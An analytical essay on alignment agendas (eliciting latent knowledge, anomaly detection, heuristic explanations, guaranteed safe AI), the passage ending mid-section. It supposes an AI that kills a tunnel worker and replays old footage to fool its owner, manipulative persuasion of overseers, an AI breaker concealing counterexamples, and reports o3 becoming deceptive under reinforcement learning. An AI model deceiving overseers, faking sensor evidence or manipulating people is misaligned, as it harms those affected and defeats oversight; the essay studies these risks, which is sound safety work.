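AlphaZero provides a different kind of evidence because it learned chess without human games or text. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) developed a way to extract concepts from its activations, including ones that human players did not appear to have. They illustrated each of these new concepts with positions and showed them to four leading grandmasters, who became better at solving such positions.

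This is some evidence against a strong version of the natural abstraction hypothesis, because AlphaZero seems to have found useful concepts that people had missed in centuries of play. But it suggests that people can learn at least some of an AI's unfamiliar concepts from examples. People don't need to start with the same concepts as the AI if they can extend their own.

The study was small, and the grandmasters saw only concepts simple enough for the researchers' method to extract and illustrate with a few positions. Chess also makes teaching unusually easy, because the rules are fixed and a strong program can check whether a move is good. Someone learning an AI's concept of a safe economic policy would have no such check.

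### What alignment training shows

Alignment training is a more practical test of whether models share evaluative concepts. If a model has one concept of good behaviour and uses it everywhere, training it to behave better in one setting should also improve its behaviour in others.

Anthropic has found cases where this happens. In experiments on older Claude models, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas (*Teaching Claude Why*, 2026). The model's own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas then fell to about zero, even though advising someone is quite different from facing temptation oneself. Training on stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should act and why.

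Training the model directly on cases like those in the test, by contrast, improved its performance on that test but not on separate audits of its behaviour. It seems to have learned what to do in that kind of case without learning the principle behind it. A developer who looked only at the test would have had trouble telling whether the model had learned the principle.

Jack Lindsey (2026) describes Anthropic's overall experience less favourably. He writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

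These findings complicate Dalrymple's idea of a single direction from good to evil. He would predict the success with ethical advice. But if good behaviour in different settings depended mainly on one internal direction, narrow results should be unusual, whereas Lindsey describes them as common. The models might have several partly separate concepts of good behaviour, or one concept that guides their actions only in some settings. Behaviour alone cannot distinguish these explanations. The second would be a problem with motivation, which can arise even if the model shares the human concept perfectly. Yudkowsky's worry about aiming an AI reliably does not depend on a mismatch in concepts either.

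### Why the agreement might not last

Today's language models learn from text that people wrote using human concepts. Photographs also reflect human interests, since people choose what to photograph and how to frame it. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues that models' growing ability is unlikely to explain all of the agreement between their representations, because a representation depends on the data as well as on the model. Much of the similarity between models could therefore come from training on data that humans produced.

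Stronger systems may depend less on human data. Developers increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for results such as working code, whatever concepts they used. Future systems could also learn from their own experiments or from data that other AI systems produced. Dalrymple thinks too much reinforcement learning made OpenAI's model o3 deceptive, and that similar training makes Claude behave less morally when it writes code. He expects companies to limit such training because customers will avoid models that lie to them. But this gives developers less reason to correct failures that customers don't notice.

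The design of AI may change as well. In the discussion of *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, Wentworth said he expected roughly one more change as important as the transformer before AI becomes powerful enough to transform the world. If he is right, evidence about transformers would be only indirect evidence about the systems that matter most.

The theorem about natural latents gives a reason to expect some agreement to survive these changes. It assumes only that the person and the AI predict the same observations and that the AI's variables explain how those observations are related, so the AI need not have learned from people. Temperature would still be a good summary of a gas for an AI that had never read a physics book. The theorem gives less reason to expect agreement about goodness, because nobody has shown that goodness is a natural latent of anything. An AI that deals with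 people will still need to predict their moral judgments, but it could do so without ever using those judgments to decide what to do.

### What results would change people's minds

Tests on AI systems that learned with little or no human data would best separate the influence of the world from the influence of human text. For example, researchers could train a model on a robot's sensor readings and check whether it learns to distinguish the same objects that people do as it becomes more capable. Growing agreement on fine distinctions would strengthen Wentworth's view. If agreement rose at first and then fell as the model's predictions became more accurate than people's, that would be strong evidence for Yudkowsky's view.

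Measuring how long a translation has to be would also help. Simple classifiers were able to find the truth in the quirky models' activations. If equally simple classifiers kept working in much stronger models, including on facts that experts could check only afterwards, the worst-case scenarios for eliciting latent knowledge would look less realistic. If the classifiers had to become steadily more complicated, developers would have an early warning of an ontology mismatch.

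The chess study suggests a third test. Researchers could identify the features that contribute most to a strong model's performance and test how many of them experts can learn. If no expert could learn some of these features, even with good teaching, that would be the clearest sign of alien concepts so far. The test would need to include features that are hard to illustrate, because leaving them out would make human learning look more successful than it is.

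Alfour gave Dalrymple a list of developments that would count as progress on goodness. It includes reliable solutions to problems of political coordination, widely accepted answers to some long-standing disputes, such as abortion and euthanasia, and an account of morality that experts agree removes much of the confusion. Dalrymple predicts that confusion about the classic moral dilemmas will be mostly cleared up by 2032, though most people may not have heard the answers by then. Alfour thinks this prediction is too far removed from present evidence to bet humanity's future on.

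## Which human concepts each agenda still needs

Researchers designed these agendas for AI systems whose concepts might be very unlike human ones, but people still have to specify what the systems should protect. The agendas differ in how much of a human concept people must supply and where they supply it.

Suppose an AI controls the pumps and fans in a tunnel where a worker is repairing a pipe. Gas has leaked in, and the AI proposes a long sequence of pump and fan settings to clear it. The owner will approve a plan only if the worker will be alive afterwards. The AI predicts camera pictures, gas levels and radio calls very accurately, but its model has no variable for a person. The worker instead contributes a little to many of its thousands of variables for patterns in air, heat, sound and working hours. Under one plan the worker walks out, but under another she dies and the AI plays old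 footage and radio calls so that everything appears normal.

### Eliciting latent knowledge needs a translation

A reporter would have to work out from the AI's variables whether the worker survives. Let s be the state of the AI's model once it has considered a plan, and let W be 1 if she survives and 0 if she doesn't. An exact translation is a function g with

g(s) = W

in every situation that could arise. No such function exists if two situations produce the same s but different values of W. For example, the worker might go into a side passage that no sensor covers. If nothing the AI predicts depends on what happens there, s can be the same whether she is resting or dead. The AI then doesn't know whether she is alive, so it has no knowledge for a reporter to elicit, and the owner gets no answer.

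The plan with the old footage is different because the AI can forecast a normal picture only by having a model that reflects the replay, so s is not the same as when the worker walks out. Christiano and colleagues have the intuition that a translation should exist in such cases, though they cannot specify it precisely. The AI's model and the human model both predict well because both correspond to reality in some way, so a translator could go from the AI's variables to reality, and from reality to the human concept. This intuition is most convincing for facts that affect many observations. Whether someone is alive is usually such a fact, because living people talk, move and turn up for work.

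The AI doesn't have to think in terms of people. Christiano and colleagues expect that even an AI that forecasts society without referring to any individual would predict well what individuals will say. It could then predict how the owner would use "alive" in any hypothetical case, such as a worker in a coma, which they count as understanding the question. But without a variable for individual people, the translation is probably longer, which increases the risk that training will produce a reporter that only predicts the owner's opinion.

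### Narrow elicitation

Christiano and colleagues try to use few concepts through narrow elicitation, which means asking only questions that people already understand and whose answers would be clear to anyone who knew what had happened. The reporter doesn't have to teach people new concepts, and it can attribute to chance any events that they have no way to describe.

"Is the worker alive?" normally has a clear answer, but a strange enough plan could make it unclear, such as one in which the AI freezes her body in the hope that somebody could later revive it. Christiano and colleagues argue that safety doesn't depend on getting such cases right, because something has already gone wrong once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy. The owner can therefore reject any plan unless the answer is clearly yes.

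The main question is why people appear to be safe. In the usual explanation, the AI keeps the worker safe, she gets on with her life, and a working camera records her. But the picture might not come from the camera, or the camera might be pointing at a moving image. The figure on the screen could be an automaton, or the worker herself with tiny computers controlling some of her neurons. These alternatives look normal only if someone takes great care to make them look that way. The reporter has to distinguish the usual explanation from the alternatives, but it doesn't have to describe the alternatives.

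The same approach helps with identity. An AI might model a chair as constantly changing fields, so that "the same chair" refers to nothing in its model. If someone swaps the chair for an identical one, the explanation "it looks the same because nothing happened to it" is still plainly wrong. Similarly, the worker who leaves the tunnel should look like the worker who entered because people change little in an hour, not because someone substituted a double.

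If it is unclear whether an object is the real thing, people can ask about its history. Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI that makes a strawberry from scratch. Nobody can say exactly which arrangements of atoms are strawberries, but people can ask whether this one grew on a plant, whether that plant grew from a seed, and so on back to a plant that existed before the AI did anything unusual. In the worker's case, they could trace her back to the person who arrived that morning.

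A human concept can be useful even if it is mistaken. Suppose people think bad air causes flu, while the AI's model represents viruses but not bad air. If ten guests catch flu at a party, the reporter should ideally report that bad air was present, because people use that term for whatever makes guests fall ill together. If a terrorist poisoned all ten, it should answer that bad air was not the cause.

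These examples involve fairly tidy models built from atoms, fields or viruses, but Christiano and colleagues worry most about messy ones. A messy model might predict the worker's appearance from a huge number of correlations, none of which corresponds to her body surviving from one moment to the next. Her death would change so many observations that an accurate predictor would probably still represent it somehow. But a careful imitation of her survival would look the same as actual survival. Only the AI's reasons for predicting that appearance would differ, and in a messy model the usual reasons may not be clearly distinct from the others.

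### Indirect normativity

Knowing that people are safe doesn't determine what an AI should do for them. To decide that, Christiano and colleagues turn to indirect normativity, which defines what is good by a procedure, such as deferring to people's later judgment, rather than by a list of values.

In their version, a person uses narrow elicitation to find out what would happen to them over the next 24 hours under each plan. They then choose the possible future self they would most trust to decide the rest. The worker might prefer a version of herself who has eaten to one who missed a meal. That future self chooses a successor in the same way, and after many steps the last person in the chain judges the plan. The AI predicts all these choices, so nobody has to wait for them.

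People today would then only have to judge mundane facts, such as whether they are safe and fed. They would leave harder questions, such as whether an alien form of life matters morally, to successors who understand more. The AI has to keep people safe, acquire influence on their behalf and let them use it once they know what they want, but it doesn't have to predict their successors' opinions in detail. Christiano and colleagues expect these tasks to add little work for an AI that can already plan how later copies of itself would use its resources. The main addition is understanding what people mean by "safe" and how they want to change, which could be a lot of work for an AI with no variable for a person.

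Small mistakes could build up along the chain. If each daily choice had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one such mistake in ten years would be about 31 per cent. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk because people already take it when they make everyday choices that affect who they become.

The AI might also find it easier to change people's opinions than to improve their lives. *A Mike's-Eye View*, the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 overview, favours a local form of indirect normativity, in which an AI keeps its user safe, helps them learn and defers to their future self on hard questions. It treats the difference between making the world good and making the user think it is good as a real technical problem. Christiano and colleagues propose that the person who judges a possible future should not be someone living in it. If a plan would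 persuade the worker to welcome gas leaks, the persuaded version of her would not judge whether the plan was good.

It is harder to tell whether people can still decide things for themselves later than whether they are alive. Christiano and colleagues describe a ten-second advertisement, designed by a brilliant marketer, that leads a viewer, five years later, to devote their life to making paperclips. The viewer notices nothing wrong at any stage, so narrow elicitation doesn't detect the manipulation.

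As a defence, Christiano and colleagues propose comparing many possible futures. Suppose the viewer could have watched any of 1,000 advertisements and had no preference among them. If 999 of the resulting people think making paperclips is pointless, the AI should give little weight to the one who disagrees. But this could backfire if people stayed sane only in ordinary air and slowly went mad in every other mixture of gases. Averaging over the possible mixtures would then favour the judgment of people who had gone mad. Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI favour conditions like those people are adapted to.

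This defence requires the AI to know which conditions matter to human reasoning and to answer questions about futures that never happen. Christiano and colleagues think answering such questions could remain an open problem even if narrow elicitation worked. So if an AI's concepts were very different from human ones, it might still be able to report whether the worker is alive, but there is much less reason to think it could protect her ability to make up her own mind. That ability depends on ideas such as judgment and undue influence, which are closer to the reflective concepts that Yudkowsky least expects an AI to share.

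### Anomaly detection relies on trusted cases

With a working anomaly detector, nobody would have to find the worker in the AI's model. The owner would collect past shifts after which workers appeared on camera and really were alive. The detector would flag the replayed footage because the AI's usual reasons for predicting such pictures no longer applied.

The Alignment Research Center's proposal starts from cases where what looks safe is safe. People have to use their own concept of safety to decide which cases those are.

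A set of examples also doesn't fully determine what should count as normal. If every worker in the trusted shifts walked out, the detector might raise an alarm when rescuers carry one out alive. If all of them had breathed a slow poison that nobody knew about, the detector would treat being poisoned as normal. More varied cases would reduce the false alarms but would be harder to check. Matolcsi, in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection*, doubts that any set could be diverse enough and still contain no misbehaviour by the AI.

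With only one sensor, the detector also can't identify which step in the chain of causes people care about. The camera might usually show a worker both because she is alive and because nobody has ever had to rescue her. Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* (2022) describes a way to point to something inside a model by looking for the reason certain outputs are correlated. The post uses gliders as its example, but says the method would apply equally to finding "strawberry" in a model of quantum fields.

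A heartbeat sensor and a breathing sensor could serve the same purpose for the worker as the camera and the scale do for the diamond. They would respond together far more often than by chance, because a living person sets off both. The method would look for whatever produces this correlation in the AI's computation, even if the cause was spread over thousands of variables.

The choice of sensors then largely determines the concept. For example, a camera and a badge reader would both respond to a dead worker on a trolley. The AI's model must also contain a common reason for the two readings. The theorem about natural latents gives some grounds to expect this, but a model that used a separate rule for every combination of readings might not contain a common reason. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano still expects explanations to help define training goals by the causes of such regularities.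 ARC has done little on this recently because he thinks finding explanations at all will probably be the main bottleneck.

### Heuristic explanations rely on a catastrophe detector

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants an estimator that would calculate how often a catastrophe detector returns 1, using an explanation of the arithmetic that leads to that result. The estimator would not have to find the worker either, but the detector has to return 1 when the worker dies. ARC treats the AI and the detector as one combined network in this calculation, so the explanation already covers the human concept.

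The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* (2024) presents its approach as having an advantage over eliciting latent knowledge, because the probability that a detector returns 1 is mathematically well defined, while "diamond" is an informal concept. But the definition is only as good as the detector, and ARC did not know how to build one that would be both reliable and compatible with a useful AI.

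Its default idea was to use a weaker AI that people trust. This AI could spend much longer than the stronger one examining each fan setting. It could question the stronger AI about the purpose of each setting, run its own experiments and flag anything it didn't understand. People would then be assuming that they share concepts with the weaker AI instead of the stronger one. This is a more modest assumption, especially if the weaker AI resembles today's language models and the concept is as familiar as being alive.

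If the detector detected even one in a trillion hidden deaths, a good enough estimator could in principle tell a dangerous AI from a safe one. But if the detector could never detect a particular way of killing the worker, and the AI knew this, the estimate would miss the danger. False alarms could also hide it. If harmless plans set off the detector one time in a billion, those alarms would be a thousand times as common as a real signal of one in a trillion.

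ARC makes catastrophe easier to define by restricting it to events that must never happen. It counts the destruction of all life on Earth as catastrophic, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian as merely undesirable. People would disagree less about whether a plan had destroyed all life than about whether it had harmed someone, so a detector for extreme outcomes needs a less precise concept of harm. The death of one worker might not count as catastrophic by ARC's standard, so the tunnel's owner would need a more sensitive detector.

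ARC gave this work low priority because it thought it was more likely to fail at estimating the probability of catastrophe than at defining catastrophe usefully. Its June 2026 overview lists "something to align to" among the ingredients its plan requires. This would be a mathematically defined function that scores a model's outputs, or perhaps states of the world, and it could be too slow to use in practice. The overview's author calls this the most neglected part of the agenda and expects it will be years before ARC can test techniques for it.

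Both kinds of function still face the problem of the missing variable. A function that scores outputs has to predict how a list of fan settings would affect the worker, while one that scores states of the world needs a description of those states. If that description comes from the AI's own model, somebody still has to identify which part of it represents the worker.

### Guaranteed safe AI relies on people's vocabulary

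In guaranteed safe AI, people include the worker in the world model themselves, and the verifier rejects any plan that the AI can't prove safe using the variables those people chose. The owner may lose a useful plan when this happens, but the AI's alien concepts haven't endangered the worker.

Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, an entry in a 2025 survey of AI safety research, says the agenda doesn't require a solution to ELK but "does require that we solve ontology". This is right if "ontology" means choosing variables that describe what people care about and connecting them to the world, which doesn't require finding the corresponding variables inside the AI.

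Dalrymple and colleagues require the world model to be detailed enough to express the safety specification. A variable for the gas level near the worker would let the owner set a limit on it, but the worker could also drown, overheat or fall. Adding a variable called "alive" doesn't help until someone writes rules for how gas, heat and water affect it. A simpler set of variables can make the specification easier to write and the proof easier to find, but may make the predictions less accurate.

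The most rigorous kind of world model that Dalrymple and colleagues describe would come with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of physics, meaning that it allows for everything that could happen in a more detailed physical model. The proof requires a relation that assigns each detailed physical state one or more simpler descriptions. But if one of those descriptions is "a living worker", physics alone doesn't determine which arrangements of atoms it should cover. People have to decide that, or trust a trained network to recognise living workers.

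The specification could instead refer to people's judgment. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that harm might depend on how a group of wise people would judge an outcome, which resembles indirect normativity. The world model would then have to predict those people's judgments. Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that any model of human behaviour can be both understandable and highly accurate, and suggest that the model cover a range of possible behaviour instead. This approach works well for proving that a fan won't hit anyone, whatever they do. But if the model allows the wise people to approve or disapprove of any plan, nobody can prove that they would approve of a particular one.

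The variables also have to match the real tunnel. If a second worker has entered without a badge, a proof that everyone listed in the model survives doesn't cover that worker. Dalrymple and colleagues propose sensors that erase their secret cryptographic keys when someone tampers with them, so that they can no longer sign readings. This would make it much harder to replay old footage. But a valid signature shows only that the reading came from an intact sensor. If the worker has left her badge on a hook, the badge reader will report the wrong position for her even though nobody has tampered with it.

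### Where the assumption goes

| Agenda | What people must supply | Where it enters | If the AI's model has no variable for a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Clear questions about familiar facts | The reporter's training | The reporter needs a translation, which may be very long or may not exist |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Cases in which people really are safe | The trusted set and the choice of sensors | Detection can work if a death disturbs the usual reasons for the readings |
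| Heuristic explanations | A test for unacceptable outcomes | The catastrophe detector | The estimator can still work, but the detector must recognise a death |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Variables, a specification and a link to sensors | The world model and specification | The AI must use people's variables, or the verifier rejects its plan |

Eliciting latent knowledge weakens the assumption of shared concepts. The AI and its overseers don't need the same variables, but there must be a translation between the two sets of variables, and a competitive training method must be able to find it. Anomaly detection weakens the assumption further, because nobody has to produce the translation. But it still requires the usual reasons in the AI's model to stop applying at roughly the point where people would say something had gone wrong, and nobody has shown that this happens.

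Heuristic explanations and guaranteed safe AI don't need to assume that the AI being checked shares human concepts, but they still rely on those concepts elsewhere. ARC would probably have to rely on a weaker AI's understanding of harm. Guaranteed safe AI relies on the people who write the specification, and on any network they use to recognise concepts they can't define. This is an improvement when the most capable AI also has the most alien concepts, because people can choose a detector or vocabulary that they understand better.

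All four agendas can protect the worker's life better than they can protect her ability to decide things for herself later. The tunnel's owner can collect examples of shifts that people survived, test for deaths and set limits on gas. It would be much harder to collect examples of people who were certainly not subtly manipulated by a more capable AI, or to write a formal limit on such manipulation.

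## What each agenda gives up in tractability

Developers who trust that an AI shares their concepts can use simple training methods on the largest existing models, but researchers who drop that assumption have to accept other drawbacks. The table compares the four agendas by the largest system each has handled, the extra computation each needs, how researchers discover that an idea is wrong, and how much each reduces an AI's usefulness.

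| Agenda | Largest system so far | Extra computation | How researchers discover a mistake | Usefulness sacrificed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Language models with billions of weights, on facts people could check; none in the worst case | Slightly more than ordinary training | Someone describes a counterexample | Very little |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection | Language models with up to 8 billion weights, on some tasks | About 0.1 to 12 seconds per input on a model with 2 billion weights | Tests with planted errors and backdoors | Unfamiliar plans, including good ones |
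| Heuristic explanations | Trained networks with 32 weights; random networks with 256 neurons per layer | About as much again as training | Comparison with sampling | Very little |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Software such as an operating-system kernel | A search for a proof of each output | A checker for proofs; observation for world models | Anything without a proof of safety |

### Size and generality

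The sizes in the table are hard to compare because "handled" means something different in each row. Simple classifiers have found true answers inside large language models, but worst-case work on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) requires a method that succeeds on every predictor anyone can coherently describe. No known method does this even for a hypothetical, neatly structured Bayes net.

Researchers on ELK also have no assurance that a solution exists. Christiano and colleagues hoped to find either a method that works on paper or a test case that defeats every method they can think of. Such a test case would weaken their intuition that the problem is solvable. They could not say whether ontology identification, such as finding where an unfamiliar model represents the diamond, made up 50 per cent of the remaining difficulty or 5 per cent. The other main difficulty they expected was learned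 optimisation, where training produces a predictor that does its own learning or pursues its own goals.

In its work on heuristic explanations, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to explain a network fully, in a form that an algorithm can use. Most researchers who study the insides of networks want a partial explanation that a person can follow, which can be useful even if it covers one small part of a model. The largest trained network that ARC more or less fully understands has 32 weights, and a language model with 8 billion weights is 250 million times as large.

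An example in the Alignment Research Center's June 2026 overview shows why a partial explanation would not be enough. Checking neurons one at a time can't rule out deception, because a single neuron can't be deceptive and any deception would come from the way neurons interact. ARC therefore wants to divide a network into pieces that are simple and independent of each other, so that harmless pieces can't combine to do harm. Leaving out some of the pieces would make the estimated rate of catastrophe unreliable. If the unexplained part of a network could cause a catastrophe on one input in a million, an estimate of one in a billion might be a thousand times too low.

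ARC gives up human insight for this completeness. If ARC succeeded, developers could learn how often a model would cause a catastrophe without learning why.

Learned structure is the main obstacle to handling larger networks. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) describes methods for several estimation problems, all with random rather than learned parameters. In late 2025, ARC could solve its problem about random planes but not the version in which a learning algorithm had chosen the planes.

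Guaranteed safe AI has the strongest record on real systems, such as the seL4 kernel, but it gives up generality because someone must write a world model and a specification for each new use. The proofs about seL4, for example, don't help someone who wants an AI to run a hospital.

### Targets for extra computation

Christiano and colleagues set the cost target for ELK by comparison with an "unaligned benchmark", the model a developer would train without any attempt at honest reporting. A solution must provide a modified model that produces the same outputs and can then answer a question in ordinary language. It has to meet four conditions:

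- Training takes a similar amount of computation.
- The finished model runs in a similar time.
- Its loss is similar when nobody asks it a question.
- It never gives an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another.

They set such a strict target because they expect strong incentives to build AI that chooses plans nobody understands. If the safe version were much more expensive, somebody might deploy the unsafe one despite the risk.

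ARC's later target for heuristic explanations is looser, allowing as much computation for explaining a network as for training it. But the ELK proposals that failed because they needed too much computation would still fail under this target, because in the worst case, teaching people everything a predictor knows could take any multiple of the computation used to train it.

The delay that an alignment tax causes is one way to judge it. Suppose the cost of training a given model halves every H months. A developer with a fixed budget whose method costs k times as much as ordinary training then falls behind by

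H × log₂(k) months.

If H were 6, a doubling would cause a 6-month delay, and a factor of 100 would cause a delay of about 40 months. A few companies might agree to wait 6 months, but a 40-month delay would leave the safe model far behind its competitors.

ARC's conjecture limits the time for finding an explanation to a constant multiple of the training time, but that constant could be 1 or 100, so the conjecture doesn't guarantee the smaller figure. Developers would also need compute for the estimates themselves. Each estimate may take as long as sampling would, and training a model to lower its estimated catastrophe rate would require many of them.

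ELK also requires careful human labelling, because systematic mistakes in the labels favour the human simulator. If an honest reporter needs 10,000 labelled examples, people's error rate has to be well below 1 in 10,000. Christiano and colleagues thought people could be confident enough in their labels even if the error rate had to be below one in a billion, provided that an AI critic pointed out possible mistakes and people skipped cases they were unsure about. They also expected the reporter to need a lot of data in the hardest cases, where honest translation is complicated. Letting the reporter reuse parts of the predictor might reduce the data needed, but it could also favour the human simulator.

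### Usefulness

A solution to ELK would let an AI keep searching through plans that no human could follow, and its owner would reject only those that led to bad answers. Heuristic explanations would similarly preserve a model's usefulness, because developers would train away its dangerous tendencies without restricting the kinds of plan it may propose.

Anomaly detection gives up more because a detector can identify a case as different without establishing that it is harmful. Suppose an AI makes a million decisions a day, one of them harmful, and the detector flags that one along with 0.1 per cent of the harmless ones. People then have about 1,000 cases to review each day, only one of which is harmful. If they can't understand the cases, the only safe choice is to reject them all. The rejected cases would be a small fraction of the AI's decisions, but they could include the new ideas people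 most wanted from a capable AI.

In guaranteed safe AI, the owner can't use a plan without a valid certificate, even if the plan is good. A plan may lack a certificate because it is unsafe, because the world model is too cautious, or because the proof is too hard to find, and the owner can't tell which from a failed search for a proof. The loss of good plans could be small for an AI that translates computer programs, where the specification is clear, but almost total for a chatbot, because nobody knows how to specify harmful advice.

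### Learning that an idea is wrong

Many machine-learning researchers told Christiano and colleagues that they distrusted theoretical work on alignment because it gets little feedback and has only a tenuous connection to the real risks. Christiano and colleagues share many of these concerns, but they argue that worst-case research can be easier than experimental work. They can test many training methods on paper in the time it would take to implement and test one. The worst-case standard also narrows the search, since one counterexample can eliminate a whole family of methods. They can also study failures that today's models are too weak to exhibit. Experiments on those failures might become possible only shortly before somebody needs the answer.

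This argument is convincing when it comes to rejecting bad ideas. In the 2022 contest, the organisers had a counterexample for each main family of proposals without training any models. But paper tests are much worse at confirming a good idea, since a method may survive only because nobody has thought of the right counterexample. They also make it difficult for outsiders to contribute through experiments. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), a visitor's account, describes ELK as making sense philosophically but being hard to translate into experiments on current models.

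ARC had a related problem before 2025, when it had no benchmark for judging whether its estimates were good enough. Sampling now serves as that benchmark. Researchers can give sampling and ARC's method the same amount of computation and compare their errors. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano sees a significant chance that, if the agenda fails, ARC will know within 6 to 12 months.

Experiments on anomaly detection are also quick, and they soon showed that EleutherAI's detectors were unreliable. But poor results from particular detectors leave open whether another definition of "the usual reason" would work, and ARC has no precise conjecture about anomaly detection to refute.

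In guaranteed safe AI, a checker can reject an invalid proof at once, while mistakes in the world model may stay hidden until events contradict its predictions. Engineers can use old records to look for these mistakes, but the records may contain nothing like a rare disaster.

### The 2021 forecasts

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" (2021) gives only Christiano's estimates of ELK's prospects, though he and his two co-authors had different views. He put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at about 50 per cent, and the chance of major progress within a year, enough to qualitatively change their picture of the problem, at 25 per cent. All three were optimistic that by the end of 2022 they would have made significant progress towards either solving ELK or understanding clearly why it is hard.

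No worst-case solution appeared in 2022 or in the four years after it. By late 2022 ARC was working on anomaly detection and heuristic explanations instead, but this didn't bring a solution to ELK any closer, and by 2026 ARC had mostly set anomaly detection aside as well. The more natural reading is that the major progress did not happen, an outcome Christiano had given a 75 per cent chance. A generous judge might count ARC's change of approach as major progress because it was a qualitative one.

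The joint prediction was somewhat more accurate. Researchers now have a longer list of methods that fail and a better idea of why they fail. Christiano and colleagues had said that a counterexample that cleanly captured the fundamental difficulty would itself be major progress, but ARC moved on without one.

The forecast that ELK is solvable remains open, because failing to find a method is only weak evidence that none exists. Suppose, as an invented figure, that the work since 2021 had a 30 per cent chance of finding a solution if there was one. Someone who began at 50 per cent should then lower their estimate to

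(0.5 × 0.7) / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 41 per cent.

ARC soon turned to other problems, so the true chance of finding a solution may have been below 30 per cent. If so, the estimate should fall by less.

### What AI mathematicians make cheaper

Writing proofs used to take so much work that it was a major obstacle to guaranteed safe AI, but it now takes far less. Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof of Fermat's Last Theorem runs to 129 pages and relies on a great deal of earlier mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published a version that a computer can check in full. Dozens of AI agents, directed by one researcher, wrote its 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days.

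*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a second attempt in which 1,000 agents, with no researcher steering them, proved the theorem again in 28.7 hours. They produced a third as much text as the agents in the first attempt, and their proof was one-seventh as long.

Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports a still larger project, a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which are the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The original proof fills about 15,000 pages. Axiom's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

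In these projects people already knew what they wanted to prove. For the second proof of Fermat's theorem, the agents received 60 statements to prove, the definitions used in those statements, 47 lemmas from the first proof and a one-sentence sketch of the approach. Axiom's agents began with a blueprint, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues made public in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, the mathematician with a grant to formalise Fermat's theorem thinks we learn nothing about mathematics from Anthropic's proof but a great deal about what formalisation can now do. AI has found new mathematics elsewhere, but there too it usually starts from a precise question.

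In the first Fermat project, the agents had to write many definitions themselves. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* explains that a program then compared the final statement with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of Lean proofs. A bad intermediate definition could have wasted the agents' time, but it could not have made the final theorem false, because it is stated in Mathlib's terms. A safety proof lacks this protection because its final statement uses the definitions in the world model and the specification, and no library contains an agreed definition of harm to compare them with.

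Formalisation can expose missing assumptions. Axiom found dropped hypotheses in the published arguments and had to resolve 34 noteworthy deviations from the published record. Lean would reject a proof that a tank never overflows if it relied on an unstated limit on the inflow. But once an engineer stated a limit that made the proof work, Lean would accept the proof, even if the next storm would exceed that limit. AI can help people search records for such storms, but making proofs easier to produce does not make the records more complete.

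Well-posed estimation problems are also becoming cheaper to solve. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026), in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators*, reported on a stronger version of ARC's matching sampling principle. With n samples, the expected squared error of sampling is σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the output. Adding this up over every n gives

σ² × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …),

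which grows without limit. The stronger conjecture was that some mechanistic estimator always achieves a finite total, which corresponds to a logarithmic speedup over sampling. ARC found estimators that do this for several problems, but an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to the general claim and proved that it works. The original principle, which asks only that an estimator match sampling, is still an open conjecture.

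The model could refute the conjecture because ARC had stated it precisely. ARC's overview says work on the matching sampling principle is easy to divide among mathematicians, with one studying transformers and another Turing machines, so it should also suit teams of AI agents. But the overview calls ARC's ideas for describing learned structure half-baked. ARC's questions about real-world data are now more definite, but they still require too much background to hand to outsiders. Christiano says AI increasingly automates ARC's technical work, but he worries that AI's conceptual research may remain "slop" optimised for short-term performance. If so, AI could solve many estimation problems while ARC still lacked the right definition of an explanation.

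ELK and anomaly detection benefit less from automated research, because much of their difficulty lies in stating the problem or judging a solution. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI systems try to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and flattery. The best AI methods beat those of 28 experienced human researchers, who had up to eight hours each. But Chen and colleagues chose failures that public benchmarks can measure, and named ELK as an example of a task that is hard to supervise. They also cited an argument that automated researchers could be dangerous on such tasks, because people might not notice the AI's mistakes.

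AI could still speed up the search for an ELK method by proposing thousands of methods as the builder and thousands of counterexamples as the breaker. But people would have to judge whether each counterexample was coherent and whether the reporter's answer in it was unambiguously wrong. They would also need reason to believe that the AI breaker had not missed or concealed a counterexample that would defeat the method.

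## Should research funds be hedged toward these agendas

All four agendas may fail, so the case for funding them depends partly on how likely simpler methods are to fail. Christiano gave numerical estimates of this in *Returning to ARC*, where he explained why he was passing up other safety work in 2026 to lead the Alignment Research Center (ARC) again.

He guesses that there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that existing methods break down before AI becomes broadly superhuman, meaning that developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes human researchers obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations of trained models automatically and efficiently, including models trained on real-world data, and to answer questions about a model's behaviour that sampling cannot answer.

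### Methods that fail together

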